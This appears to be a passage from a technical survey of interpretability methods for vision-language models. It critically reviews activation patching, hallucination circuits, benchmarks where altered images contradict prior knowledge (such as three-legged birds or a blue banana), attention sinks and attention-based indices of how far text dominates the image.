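The result for recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B almost reversed when the researchers used random noise instead of a picture as the reference input. After they patched in the question's tokens from the run with the original picture, the model named the object correctly for every drawing and 82% of the photographs. The question's tokens thus contain the object's identity, although they almost never determined the answer when the image tokens showed a different object. Salazar and colleagues conclude that patching into a noisy image can reveal a fallback route that the model doesn't normally use.

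Their preferred test also makes the image and question tokens contradict each other, whereas in ordinary use they agree. The image tokens outweigh the question tokens in this conflict, but the question tokens may still contribute when the two agree.

The noise experiment also shows how much the choice of score can matter. For localization in drawings, the correct position was the most probable of the four permitted answers in all 400 cases. But the restoration score, the mediated fraction calculated from the answer's probability, was only 0.08. The model almost always gave a higher probability to "center", which was not one of the permitted answers.

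### Which attention heads carry the effect

Schaumlöffel and colleagues looked for attention heads that help LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) and InternVL-3.5-8B detect an object and draw a box around it. They first replaced the image tokens that covered the object with an average image token. InternVL's score for drawing boxes fell from 73% to 11%, and its accuracy at naming objects fell from 83% to 33%. Replacing a similar share of random tokens lowered both by less than one percentage point, so the models' answers depended on the relevant part of the image.

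To find the heads, they ran each model on 50 images with the object removed and restored one head at a time from the run with the original image. Their mediated fraction uses perplexity, the exponential of the model's average surprise at the tokens of the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{source}}}.$$

The base image lacks the object and the source image contains it. The exponential inflates partial recoveries. If restoring a head lowers the average surprise from 3 to 2, and the original image gives 1, the head removes half of the excess surprise, but the recovered fraction is 0.73.

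Most heads had fractions near zero. The influential ones were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. Detecting and locating objects relied largely on different heads. The ten strongest for each task had only one or two in common. Many heads had negative fractions, especially in InternVL, meaning that restoring them made the correct answer less likely. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that these heads carry evidence against the answer, or that their activations are incompatible with the edited image. Patching doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

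To test necessity, they set the outputs of more and more heads to zero, in order of their fractions. Accuracy at locating objects fell much faster than when they disabled heads with fractions near zero. It also fell sharply when they disabled the heads important for detection, which supports their view that the model identifies an object before locating it. Patching heads one at a time can't establish their further claim that a handful of heads mediate nearly the entire effect, because the heads' individual effects may not sum to their combined effect.

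Patching single heads can also miss an effect that is spread across many of them. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) found several influential heads in the language models for questions about directions such as left and right, but patching single heads in the vision encoders had only a weak effect. Patching whole layers showed that the encoders still passed on the directional information.

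### Circuits for hallucinated objects

Liu and colleagues asked whether the same components are involved when a model correctly says an object is absent and when it wrongly says the object is present. They used 1,000 questions per model from the adversarial part of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. After adding noise to the image tokens, they restored the attention block or the feed-forward block of one layer at a time and measured the shift towards the correct answer.

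A component belonged to the "visual grounding pathway" if its effect was larger on correct answers, and to the "hallucination pathway" if it was larger on hallucinated ones. Between 26 and 48 components per model met the statistical criteria. Grounding components were mostly in the middle and late layers, while hallucination components were mostly in the early layers and at both ends of the network.

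The patching results do not fully support the names "hallucination pathway" and "grounding pathway". When the model hallucinated, restoring a component of the hallucination pathway moved the answer slightly towards the truth on average in four of the five models, while restoring a grounding component moved it towards the wrong answer in all five. Liu and colleagues infer that the grounding components have come to represent the model's non-visual answer. But the clean run itself gives the wrong answer in these cases, so restoring any component that helps carry the model's decision should have this effect.

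They also restored all components of a pathway together. The joint effect was on average 32% of the summed absolute effects of the single components. They interpret this as redundancy, but some of it may be cancellation, since two components with effects of +1 and −1 would give 0% even if their effects added up perfectly.

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the hallucination components by 0.25 or 0.5 and tested the models on new questions. Scaling down all 30 components in LLaVA lowered its accuracy by 9 points, so they scaled down only the ten strongest in that model. The table's last column is calculated from the other two results, assuming that half of the questions were about objects that were present, as in the sample they used to choose the settings.

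| Model | Grounding / hallucination components | Wrongly says yes (%) | Accuracy (%) | Correctly says yes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 / 12 | 8.4 → 4.0 | 88.2 → 87.2 | 85 → 78 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 18 / 30 | 5.0 → 3.0 | 88.5 → 88.5 | 82 → 80 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 11 / 20 | 18.4 → 4.4 | 84.8 → 84.6 | 88 → 74 |
| InternVL3-8B | 21 / 6 | 15.6 → 5.6 | 88.4 → 86.4 | 92 → 78 |
| InternVL3-14B | 29 / 16 | 15.5 → 9.0 | 88.0 → 87.8 | 92 → 85 |

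Hallucinations fell by 40 to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. But if the models had hallucinated less and otherwise answered the same, accuracy would have risen. Llama's rate of wrong "yes" answers fell by 14 points, and its rate of correct "yes" answers fell by about as much. The intervention seems largely to have made the models less likely to answer "yes" rather than better at using the image.

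The choice of components did matter, since scaling the same number of random components in three of the models raised hallucinations by 3 points on average. On another benchmark, AMBER, the intervention also reduced hallucinations about relations between objects by 36 to 47% in three models, but reduced those about attributes appreciably in only two. The correct answer to every AMBER question used was no, so a general reluctance to say yes could explain much of the reduction, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between relations and attributes.

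Setting the grounding components to zero reduced accuracy to chance in every model. This is weaker evidence that those components carry visual information, because disabling 11 to 29 blocks might badly impair a model whatever those blocks do. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-14B, the disabled blocks included the first layer's feed-forward block. Zhang and Nanda note that the corresponding block in GPT-2 strongly influences the output regardless of the task.

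### Why a route is not a share of credit

An early application of mediation analysis to a vision-language model shows how easy it is to confuse the path an effect takes with how credit for it should be divided. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied gender bias in GLIP, a model that finds objects in a picture from a list of categories. Its bias score compares how often GLIP falsely detects each object in pictures of men and of women. Masking the people lowered the score by 33% on the MSCOCO dataset, while replacing gendered words in the text with "person" lowered it by 15%. Applying the mask only to the activations of the image encoder's attention heads produced about 53% of the full mask's effect.

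The 53% figure describes the path that the effect of masking takes through the model. The 33% and 15% figures are the total effects of two separate interventions, but Weng and colleagues use them to conclude that images contribute more than twice as much to the bias as text. Masking a person removes clothing and posture as well as gender cues, while replacing a word removes little besides gender. Changing both image and text lowered the bias by less than the sum of the separate reductions, so the two figures can't be shares of a single total.

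In the green banana example, the clean and corrupted runs differ only in the photograph, so the entire total effect of 5 is due to the photograph, and patching can only show which components carry it. Likewise, when 98% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers about relations follow the question's tokens, those tokens are carrying information from the picture, so the 98% is not comparable to a textual share. Measuring what the text contributes requires changing the text. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* does this by holding the picture fixed and patching between a question about the picture and one about what is usually true.

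## When the image and prior knowledge disagree

If someone shows a model a photograph of a three-legged chicken and asks how many legs the chicken has, the answer shows whether the model relied on the picture or on its prior knowledge. The experimenter needs no probabilities, internal activations or reference input, so such conflicts are the clearest behavioural test of whether a claim comes from the image. Working out why a model gives the wrong answer is harder.

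### Two conflict benchmarks

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built VLMBias, a benchmark of 1,392 pictures, most of them altered. For the animals, a language model listed well-known species, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side, then added a leg. People kept only pictures that clearly showed the extra leg, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, each at three resolutions. The researchers also used image generators to alter car and shoe logos, and wrote code to draw flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

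Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all correctly identified and counted everything in a set of unaltered pictures. On the benchmark, they averaged 17% overall and 2% on the animals' legs. The overall average is raised by yes-or-no questions about illusions, on which the models scored 51%, or about chance. Their average on the other six subjects is 11%.

Vo and colleagues also report a bias rate, the share of answers that match the familiar fact, because a model that was only bad at counting would give a variety of wrong numbers. The bias rate was 76%. On the animals, 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs.

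The question, "How many legs does this animal have?", doesn't name the animal. A model that answers "two" has presumably recognised a bird, so its answer depends on the image and not just the language prior, even though it doesn't depend on the legs. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the bias rate fell from 76% to 35%. They infer that the background prompts the familiar answer, but removing it may also make the altered part easier to find.

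*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao et al., 2025) introduces ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions with three pictures each. One picture shows what the question leads people to expect, such as a giraffe for a question about a tall animal with a very long neck. The other two show something else that fits the description, such as a long-necked elephant, so the text suggests the wrong answer for them. Each question follows a statement of fact that points to the expected answer, and the researchers tested the models with and without these statements. They generated the pictures with DALL·E 3 and Flux, sometimes making hundreds before one fitted.

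Without pictures, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 92% of the time and never gave either of the unexpected ones. With the pictures, it was correct on 66% of the questions with unexpected answers, compared with 70% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 98% for people. Leaving out the misleading statement lowered GPT-4o's score to 56% but raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 35% to 42%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the statement helps a stronger model identify what the question is about.

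These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4, and found that models trained specifically to count reached 36% on VLMBias. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B had near-zero accuracy on the altered animals. Those two models are small, and newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Grok-4, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

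### Not registering or overriding

A model might answer "two" because it never registered the third leg, or because it registered the leg and its prior knowledge won anyway. (The difference also matters for honesty, since a model can't report what it never registered.) The two explanations predict different results inside the network:

| Measurement | The model did not register the fact | The prior overrode the fact |
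|---|---|---|
| Internal states for the altered and ordinary pictures | Nearly the same when the answer is wrong | As different when the answer is wrong as when it is right |
| Reading the fact from the states with a probe | Fails when the answer is wrong | Succeeds even when the answer is wrong |
| Changing late components without changing the picture | Cannot bring out the right answer reliably | Can bring it out |

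In an intermediate case, the network may preserve the pixels of a third leg without computing that there are three. A measurement that recovers the leg would then suggest that prior knowledge overrode the model's count, although the model never had one. This problem matters less for colour than for counting, because naming a colour takes fewer steps.

Vo and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the leg count from vision encoders with 95% accuracy. This is evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which the encoder fails to encode the leg. But the leg count could still get lost between the encoder and the answer.

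### The arbitration study

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* that models perceive what an image shows but override it with prior knowledge. They tested ten models with up to 72 billion parameters on Visual CounterFact, a dataset of pictures that contradict world knowledge, which Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. It contains 493 objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and 727 pairs of objects with their usual sizes reversed.

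To follow the competition between "blue" and "yellow", they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the state of the last token after each layer. It shows which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. For layer $k$, the score of "blue" is

$$\ell^{(k)}_{\text{blue}} = \max_{t \in T_{\text{blue}}} \big[\mathrm{LN}(h^{(k)}) \cdot W_t\big],$$

where $h^{(k)}$ is the last token's state, LN is the final normalisation, $W_t$ holds the output weights for token $t$, and $T_{\text{blue}}$ contains six ways of writing the colour. The crossover is the first layer where "blue" overtakes "yellow" and stays ahead in the next layer. For colour, it came on average between 36 and 71% of the way through the network.

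At the final layer, "blue" was ahead in 58 to 96% of the colour examples, depending on the model. The models therefore followed the image in most of these conflicts, whereas they almost always followed prior knowledge on the legs in VLMBias. The size results are harder to interpret. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of larger, agreement with the original results was only about 50%, so the models may have been responding to keywords.

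Next, they compared examples where the image's answer won with examples where the prior's did. They measured the distance between the model's internal states for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one, at three quarters of the crossover depth. The average distance when the image won was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average when the prior won. Probes could also identify the colour early in the network, and were about equally confident in both groups. Across individual examples, the distance predicted the outcome barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53). These results are consistent with the prior overriding a colour that the model has registered.

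The comparison depends on sorting the examples correctly. For InternVL2-8B, the image-based answer scored higher under the logit lens in 58% of the colour examples, but in a later experiment on 293 of those examples, 84% of the model's answers were counted as following the image. So some of the model's supposed failures were probably correct answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also stress that the gap between the two final scores predicts a model's success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This is close to circular, because they define success as "blue" having the higher final score.

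They then used activation patching to test for causation. They ran each model on the blue banana, replaced some of its internal states at a layer near the crossover with those from a run on the yellow banana, and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". The last three columns of the table give the number of changes in 100 colour examples. The researchers didn't patch the tenth model, BLIP-2.

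| Model | Crossover (% of depth) | Image ahead at the end (%) | All tokens patched | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 36 | 91 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40 | 82 | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42 | 91 | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60 | 96 | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71 | 75 | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66 | 58 | 63 | 51 | 1 |
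| InternVL2-26B | 37 | 87 | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52 | 91 | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57 | 96 | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Patching only the last token, the usual method for language models, changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in at most 1% of cases. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the visual information being spread over many image tokens. In the layers after the patch, the last token can still receive information about the blue banana from those tokens, which outweighs the patch. This fits what Salazar and colleagues found, that information for recognising an object moves directly from the image tokens to the last token. In Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, patching the image tokens alone had a weaker effect than patching everything, so some of the information had probably already reached the text tokens.

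The 60 to 84% result for all tokens doesn't show that the crossover layer is special. If an experimenter replaces every token's state at one layer with its state from the run on the yellow banana, nothing from the blue banana reaches the later layers, so the rest of the calculation is the same as in the yellow run for at least the first word of the answer. If the model says "blue" to one picture and "yellow" to the other, the replacement must therefore change its answer at any layer.

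In 900 patched examples, no answer changed from the prior's colour to the image's. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take this as confirmation that the layer's causal influence runs in one direction. But they only inserted states from the ordinary picture. An ordinary banana is yellow, so the inserted states and the prior both supported "yellow", and the patch could not have produced "blue". Inserting the blue banana's states into the run on the yellow one would test the other direction, and if the states of all tokens are patched, the answer should change just as reliably.

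The patches also provide little evidence about why the model sometimes follows prior knowledge instead of the image. When the model already answers "yellow" for the blue banana, inserting a yellow banana doesn't change the answer. The study's case that prior knowledge overrides the image therefore depends on the comparison of internal states.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to correct the failures in three models by adding the average difference in state between altered and ordinary pictures to every token's state. At the best layer for each model, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points. For InternVL2-8B, the intervention worked best at layer 3 and had almost no effect at the crossover. They conclude that the intervention has to come before the competition begins. The early visual signal may also have been too weak in some failures, which would be closer to the model not registering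 the colour.

### Available but unused

Li and colleagues tested whether the altered leg count survives in the language model by reconstructing the picture from the model's internal states. They trained a small network and an image generator to turn the image tokens' states after the final layer back into pictures, using only real photographs so that the generator had no altered animals to learn from. Two people then examined the reconstructed animals from VLMBias. They found the altered leg count in 93% of the pictures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 98% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, although all three models answered almost none of the leg questions correctly.

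The answer can't depend on the image tokens' states after the final layer, because no later layer reads them. But the model computes those states from earlier ones, so any information in them was also available earlier. This is strong evidence that the extra leg wasn't lost on the way into the language model, but not that the model had counted the legs, because a generator can redraw three legs without any part of the network representing the number three.

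Li and colleagues made WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 altered images covering colour, size, count, weight, and place or time. They asked each question twice, once telling the model to consider only the image and once telling it to ignore the image. A model passes an item if it ranks the right answer higher both times. Six models passed 14.7% of the items on average. Choosing at random would give 25%, so the models often favoured the same answer whatever the instruction. Their answers tended to match the image for colour and size, and prior knowledge for count, weight, and place or time.

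Li and colleagues then replaced each image with a sentence stating the same thing, such as that the horse has five legs. When told to follow the evidence, the models did so 74% of the time for sentences and 46% for images. When told to ignore it, they succeeded about 69% of the time for both. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble using visual evidence when told to. But part of the difference may come from the difficulty of counting from an image, since the sentences already state the number. Li and colleagues themselves treat the sentence results as an upper bound.

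Training on the questions about place and time raised the average pass rate to 52.7%, but the pass rate for weight barely improved and the rate for count remained below those for the other subjects. The researchers suggest that training can teach a model to act on what it reads from a picture, but that weight and count require further inference. For counts, this supports the intermediate possibility.

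### How the true count reaches the answer

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs of ordinary and altered VLMBias pictures. The model was right on 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the altered ones. To look for the count inside the model, they trained a probe for each layer to predict a number from 1 to 9 using the layer's activation at the last prompt token. They trained the probes on photographs for which the model had given the correct count.

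In 49.8% of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the familiar count for an altered picture, the probe had assigned the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer. For the 7B version, the figure was 62.5%. This is better evidence of overriding than a redrawn leg, because the probe could read the true count at the position where the model produces its answer. But about half of the 3B model's failures remain unexplained. In those cases, the model may never have formed the true count, or it may have represented it in a way the probe missed.

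Zhou and colleagues then ran the 3B model on the ordinary picture and replaced the last token's state with the one from the altered picture, one layer at a time. Each time, they measured the change in the logit of the true count minus the logit of the familiar count. Patching had little effect in the early and middle layers. The average change was 0.067 after layer 26, 0.223 after layer 27 and 0.301 after the final layer. Most of the increase at layer 27 came from that layer's attention step.

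Patching the last token after the final layer exactly reproduces the output for the altered picture, so 0.301 is the total effect of the edit. By layer 27, the last token carried about three quarters of that effect. But the total effect is small, multiplying the odds of the true count against the familiar one by only 1.35. Patching shows how the effect reached the answer, but it doesn't explain why the effect wasn't larger.

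These results also qualify the claim that patching the last token fails in vision-language models. It failed near the crossover, where the image tokens still held most of the information, but it works in later layers, once the information has moved. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* also changed answers by patching the last token in the second half of the layers in five models, although its two runs differed in the question rather than the picture.

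All three studies found that models often still encode information about the altered fact when they answer from prior knowledge, so a failure in the encoder is a poor general explanation for these errors. The evidence that prior knowledge overrides visual information is stronger for colour than for counting. Probes read colour about equally well whether the model answered from the image or from prior knowledge, but they could read the true number in only about half to five eighths of the counting failures.

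### From conflict cases to ordinary images

Whether a model follows the image or its prior knowledge depends heavily on the type of conflict. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, models made the opposite error: when asked about an object's usual colour, they reported the colour they were shown. They were right 92–96% of the time with ordinary pictures but only 18–56% with recoloured ones. Switching off between 2.5 and 4.8% of the attention heads changed 68–96% of the correct answers about the usual colour, but at most 7.5% of those about the pictured colour. In that setting, models follow the image by default and rely on a small share of their attention heads to answer from prior knowledge instead. The attention-head analysis used only examples where the model had answered both questions correctly, so it left out the failures that interested Nooralahzadeh and colleagues.

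In a similar example from *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), LLaVA-NeXT assigned "moon" a 78% probability as the completion of "The wolf is howling at the" from the text alone. With a picture that suggested "sun", this fell to 17%. The rate at which priors override images therefore varies even among conflict cases, so a score on images with altered legs can't be used to estimate the rate for photographs in general.

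Relying on the prior can also be sensible for ordinary photographs. Suppose a model misreads a four-legged dog as having five legs in one photograph out of 100, and one dog photograph in 100,000 really shows five legs. When the model's visual reading is "five", a misreading is about 1,000 times more likely than a five-legged dog, so "four" is the better answer. A model that answers "four" in such cases will fail almost every time on a benchmark of five-legged dogs, but it still uses the picture and might follow it readily when the evidence is clearer or the prior is weaker.

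Conflict cases show that a model can give a fluent answer that the relevant part of the picture contradicts. When the picture shows an ordinary chicken, the same process would give the correct answer, and nobody would notice that the model had relied on prior knowledge. Researchers have to test ordinary images directly to find out how common this is.

Zhou and colleagues blurred the images in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. Between 29 and 48% of three models' answers stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, which asks whether objects are present, about half of the answers never changed. Those answers were 93% accurate, while accuracy on all questions fell from 93% to 57%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmark rewards answers that don't respond to visual detail. But a model that used the image as one would want, answering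 "no" whenever it couldn't detect the object, would produce nearly the same figures, because its original "no" answers would stay the same and mostly be right.

Removing the images lowered the three models' accuracy across the benchmarks from 55–68% to 34–38%, so many answers do depend on ordinary images. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that models often attend to the right evidence even when they answer wrongly, which suggests that they can fail to use available information even when the image is unaltered. That conclusion depends on how well attention indicates what a model has perceived.

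## Attention weights and probes

Attention weights and probes cannot show on their own that the image caused an answer, because neither method changes anything inside the model. Many researchers read attention maps as a record of which evidence the model used, and anyone who says that a model attended to the right evidence relies on this reading. Attention maps are popular partly because an ordinary run of the model already computes the weights. A probe, once trained, takes little extra computation to run.

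### From weights to contributions

In each attention head, every token has a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The head compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of that token and the ones before it, then returns a weighted sum of their values:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

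where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of image tokens, the share of token $i$'s attention that falls on the image is

$$A_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_{ij}.$$

Researchers usually average this share over heads, and often over layers and output tokens too.

The share of attention on the image tokens leaves out the tokens' values. In the made-up head below, the image tokens get 60% of the attention. Real values are vectors, but here each is a single number that measures how strongly the token favours the answer "yellow".

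| Token | Weight | Small values | Contribution | Opposite values | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image token | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | +4 | +1.2 |
| Second image token | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | −4 | −1.2 |
| Question | 0.4 | 5 | 2.00 | 5 | +2.0 |
| Output | | | 2.06 | | 2.0 |

When their values are small, the image tokens supply about 3% of the output. When their values are opposite, they cancel and supply nothing.

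Blocking the image tokens would still change this head's output. The weights have to sum to 1, so the question's weight would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the output from about 2 to 5. A token can therefore affect the output by taking attention away from other tokens, whatever its value is.

### Image tokens that always draw attention

The image tokens that receive the most attention often have small values. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends strongly to the same few image tokens whether it is processing "knife" or "cup". The paper calls these tokens visual attention sinks, after similar tokens in language models, such as the marker that starts a text. The visual sinks lie mostly in the background. Blocking text tokens from attending to them barely changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens clearly lowered it.

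*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) looked for sinks in ten more recent models. It counted an image token as a sink if the token got at least 100 times its equal share of the attention and lay outside the object in question. In seven of the models, these sinks took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image. The table shows their effect on the attention output at the layer where they were strongest. A cosine of 1 means removing the sinks' contribution leaves the direction of the output unchanged.

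| Model | Sinks' share of attention within the image (%) | Size of their contribution relative to the whole output (%) | Cosine between outputs with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29 | 3 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70 | 11 | 0.994 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77 | 16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62 | 120 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80 | 107 | 0.02 |

The two percentages are shares of different totals, which exaggerates the contrast in the first three rows. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the first text token receives more than half of the question's attention, so the visual sinks can hold less than a third of the total. The cosines are better evidence that these sinks contribute little.

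Zhang, Martin and colleagues traced the effect to the keys. A visual sink's key points in the same direction as the key of the text token that draws the most attention. When they copied that text token's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens took 91 to 97% of the attention within the image. When they removed the resemblance from the sinks' keys, the attention went back to the text token. That token also has a small value, so the output changed far less than it would in the made-up head. In the four models outside the Gemma-4 family that have strong sinks, 94 to 99% of answers stayed the same.

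In Gemma-4, most layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens, which excludes the text token that usually serves as the sink. A few image tokens draw the attention instead, but their values are of ordinary size and they supply most of the output. An attention map would not show that the sinks are essential in Gemma-4 but nearly irrelevant in Qwen3-VL.

Sinks also complicate comparisons between models. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and sinks take 2% of the attention within the image in the first and 24% in the second. Measurements also depend on the choice of layers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, places visual sinks mainly in the early layers of the vision encoder and the early stages of combining image and text. But in the models built on Qwen3, Zhang, Martin and colleagues found strong sinks from about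 the middle of the language model to its second-to-last layer.

### Whether attention explains anything

The dispute over attention as explanation began with text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that weights altered by hand no longer belong to the model that learned them, and that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. Their reply defends attention well as a source of plausible accounts. But an auditor needs a faithful account to establish that a claim is grounded, so it is a problem if several accounts are equally good.

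Parcalabescu and Frank decided against basing their multimodal score on attention. They argue that a token with low attention can still affect the output, as a pinch of salt changes the taste of a dish. They also point out that attention has no sign, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against a match between image and caption. In their attention-based relevance maps for CLIP, the correct word in a caption and the wrong word that replaced it had similar relevance. Finally, a model can have attention within the text, within the image and in both directions between them, across many heads and layers, and there is no agreed way to combine all of this into one number. Visual sinks are a counterexample to Parcalabescu and Frank's suggestion that high attention might still indicate a high contribution.

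Information about the picture can also move into the question's tokens, as it did in the patching experiments of Salazar and colleagues. A later layer that attends only to those tokens may then be using the picture even though its image attention share is zero.

### An index of text dominance

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, turned attention into an index of how far text dominates other inputs. Their Modality Dominance Index (MDI) is the average attention per text token divided by the average per non-text token:

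$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{A_T / |\mathcal{T}|}{A_O / |\mathcal{O}|}.$$

$A_T$ and $A_O$ are the total attention from the output tokens to text and non-text tokens, and $|\mathcal{T}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ are the numbers of text and non-text tokens. An index above 1 means the average text token gets more attention than the average image token. The table shows the results for two models on MMMU-Pro.

| Model | Image tokens | Layers | Attention on the image (%) | MDI |
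|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3,584 | First two | 95 | 2.3 |
| | | Middle two | 65 | 21.1 |
| | | Last two | 54 | 33.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | First two | 83 | 1.9 |
| | | Middle two | 41 | 8.1 |
| | | Last two | 28 | 15.6 |

In its last layers, Qwen2.5-VL gives the image almost twice the share of attention that LLaVA does, yet the index shows it as twice as dominated by text. This happens because Qwen2.5-VL divides each picture into six times as many tokens. Wu and colleagues themselves demonstrated this sensitivity to token count in models for other kinds of input. In a model that reads graphs (networks of connected points), repeating the graph tokens ten times raised the index from 0.20 to 1.35. The repetition added no information, but it changed the result from favouring the graph to favouring the text.

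Deleting 90% of LLaVA's image tokens lowered the index from 15.6 to about 3.5, whether the remaining tokens were chosen at random or because they seemed most informative. The index was almost the same in both cases even though the choice affected accuracy, which was 33.2% before the deletion, 30.3% with the random tokens and 33.7% with the ones that seemed most informative.

In one test, Wu and colleagues compared LLaVA's MDI with the effect of removing the images. They sorted the MMMU-Pro questions into five groups by MDI. In the group with the lowest MDI, accuracy rose from 15% to 20% without the images. In the group with the highest, where the model paid the least attention to the images, it fell from 30% to 10%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model pays least attention to images when it most needs them. But a 20-point drop means that the model was using the images in that group,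 so the result is also a reason to doubt that the index measures use. They say that the index describes how a model allocates attention and is not a causal measure. Every accuracy they report for this test is a multiple of 5%, so each group may have contained as few as 20 questions.

### What attention can locate

Attention is more useful for locating the part of a picture that a model is processing. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested four models on TextVQA, a dataset of questions about writing in photographs. They divided the attention on each part of the image when the model was asked the question by the attention on that part when the prompt was "Write a general description of the image." This reduces the influence of sinks, which draw attention under either prompt. They compared this ratio inside the box that contained the answer with the average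 over all boxes of the same size.

The ratio was above 1 in most layers of all four models, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. The models apparently found the right place but could not read what was there. In support of this, adding an enlarged crop of the answer's location to the input raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the smallest writing from 39% to 70%, and GPT-4o's from 66% to 76%.

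The same result limits how well attention can measure grounding. If the ratio is as high for wrong answers as for right ones, it can't identify the answers that depend on what the writing says. More attention to an object doesn't guarantee a better answer either. Zhang, Martin and colleagues moved the sinks' attention to the rest of the image, which raised the attention on the object in question by up to 2.6 times but left accuracy unchanged. Kang and colleagues had reported mostly small gains from a similar change, such as a rise from 84.8% to 85.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE. Those gains came from changing only heads that seemed to focus on the image. When they changed every head, the model could no longer produce answers.

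A program can still use a cleaned attention map, one with the sinks removed, to choose where to zoom in on an image. When a model became uncertain, Zhang, Martin and colleagues cropped the region with the most attention and showed it to the model again. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned one. Across the model and benchmark pairings where they tried both maps, accuracy rose by 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

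### Cutting the links

Attention knockout turns attention into an intervention by preventing chosen tokens from reading others. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, add a mask $M$ to the scores before the model converts them into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M_i\right), \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ for each link to be cut.}$$

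$K$ contains the keys of all the tokens. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so nothing passes directly from token $j$ to token $i$ in that layer. The experimenter then measures how much the probability of the original answer falls.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues applied this to four models of the LLaVA family, using six types of question about photographs and only questions the models had answered correctly. They cut the links from the whole image to the question, from the relevant objects to the question, and from the image or the question to the last position. They describe three steps: general information about the picture moves into the question's tokens in the lower layers, information about the relevant objects follows in the middle layers, and the combined information moves from the question's tokens to the last position in the higher layers.

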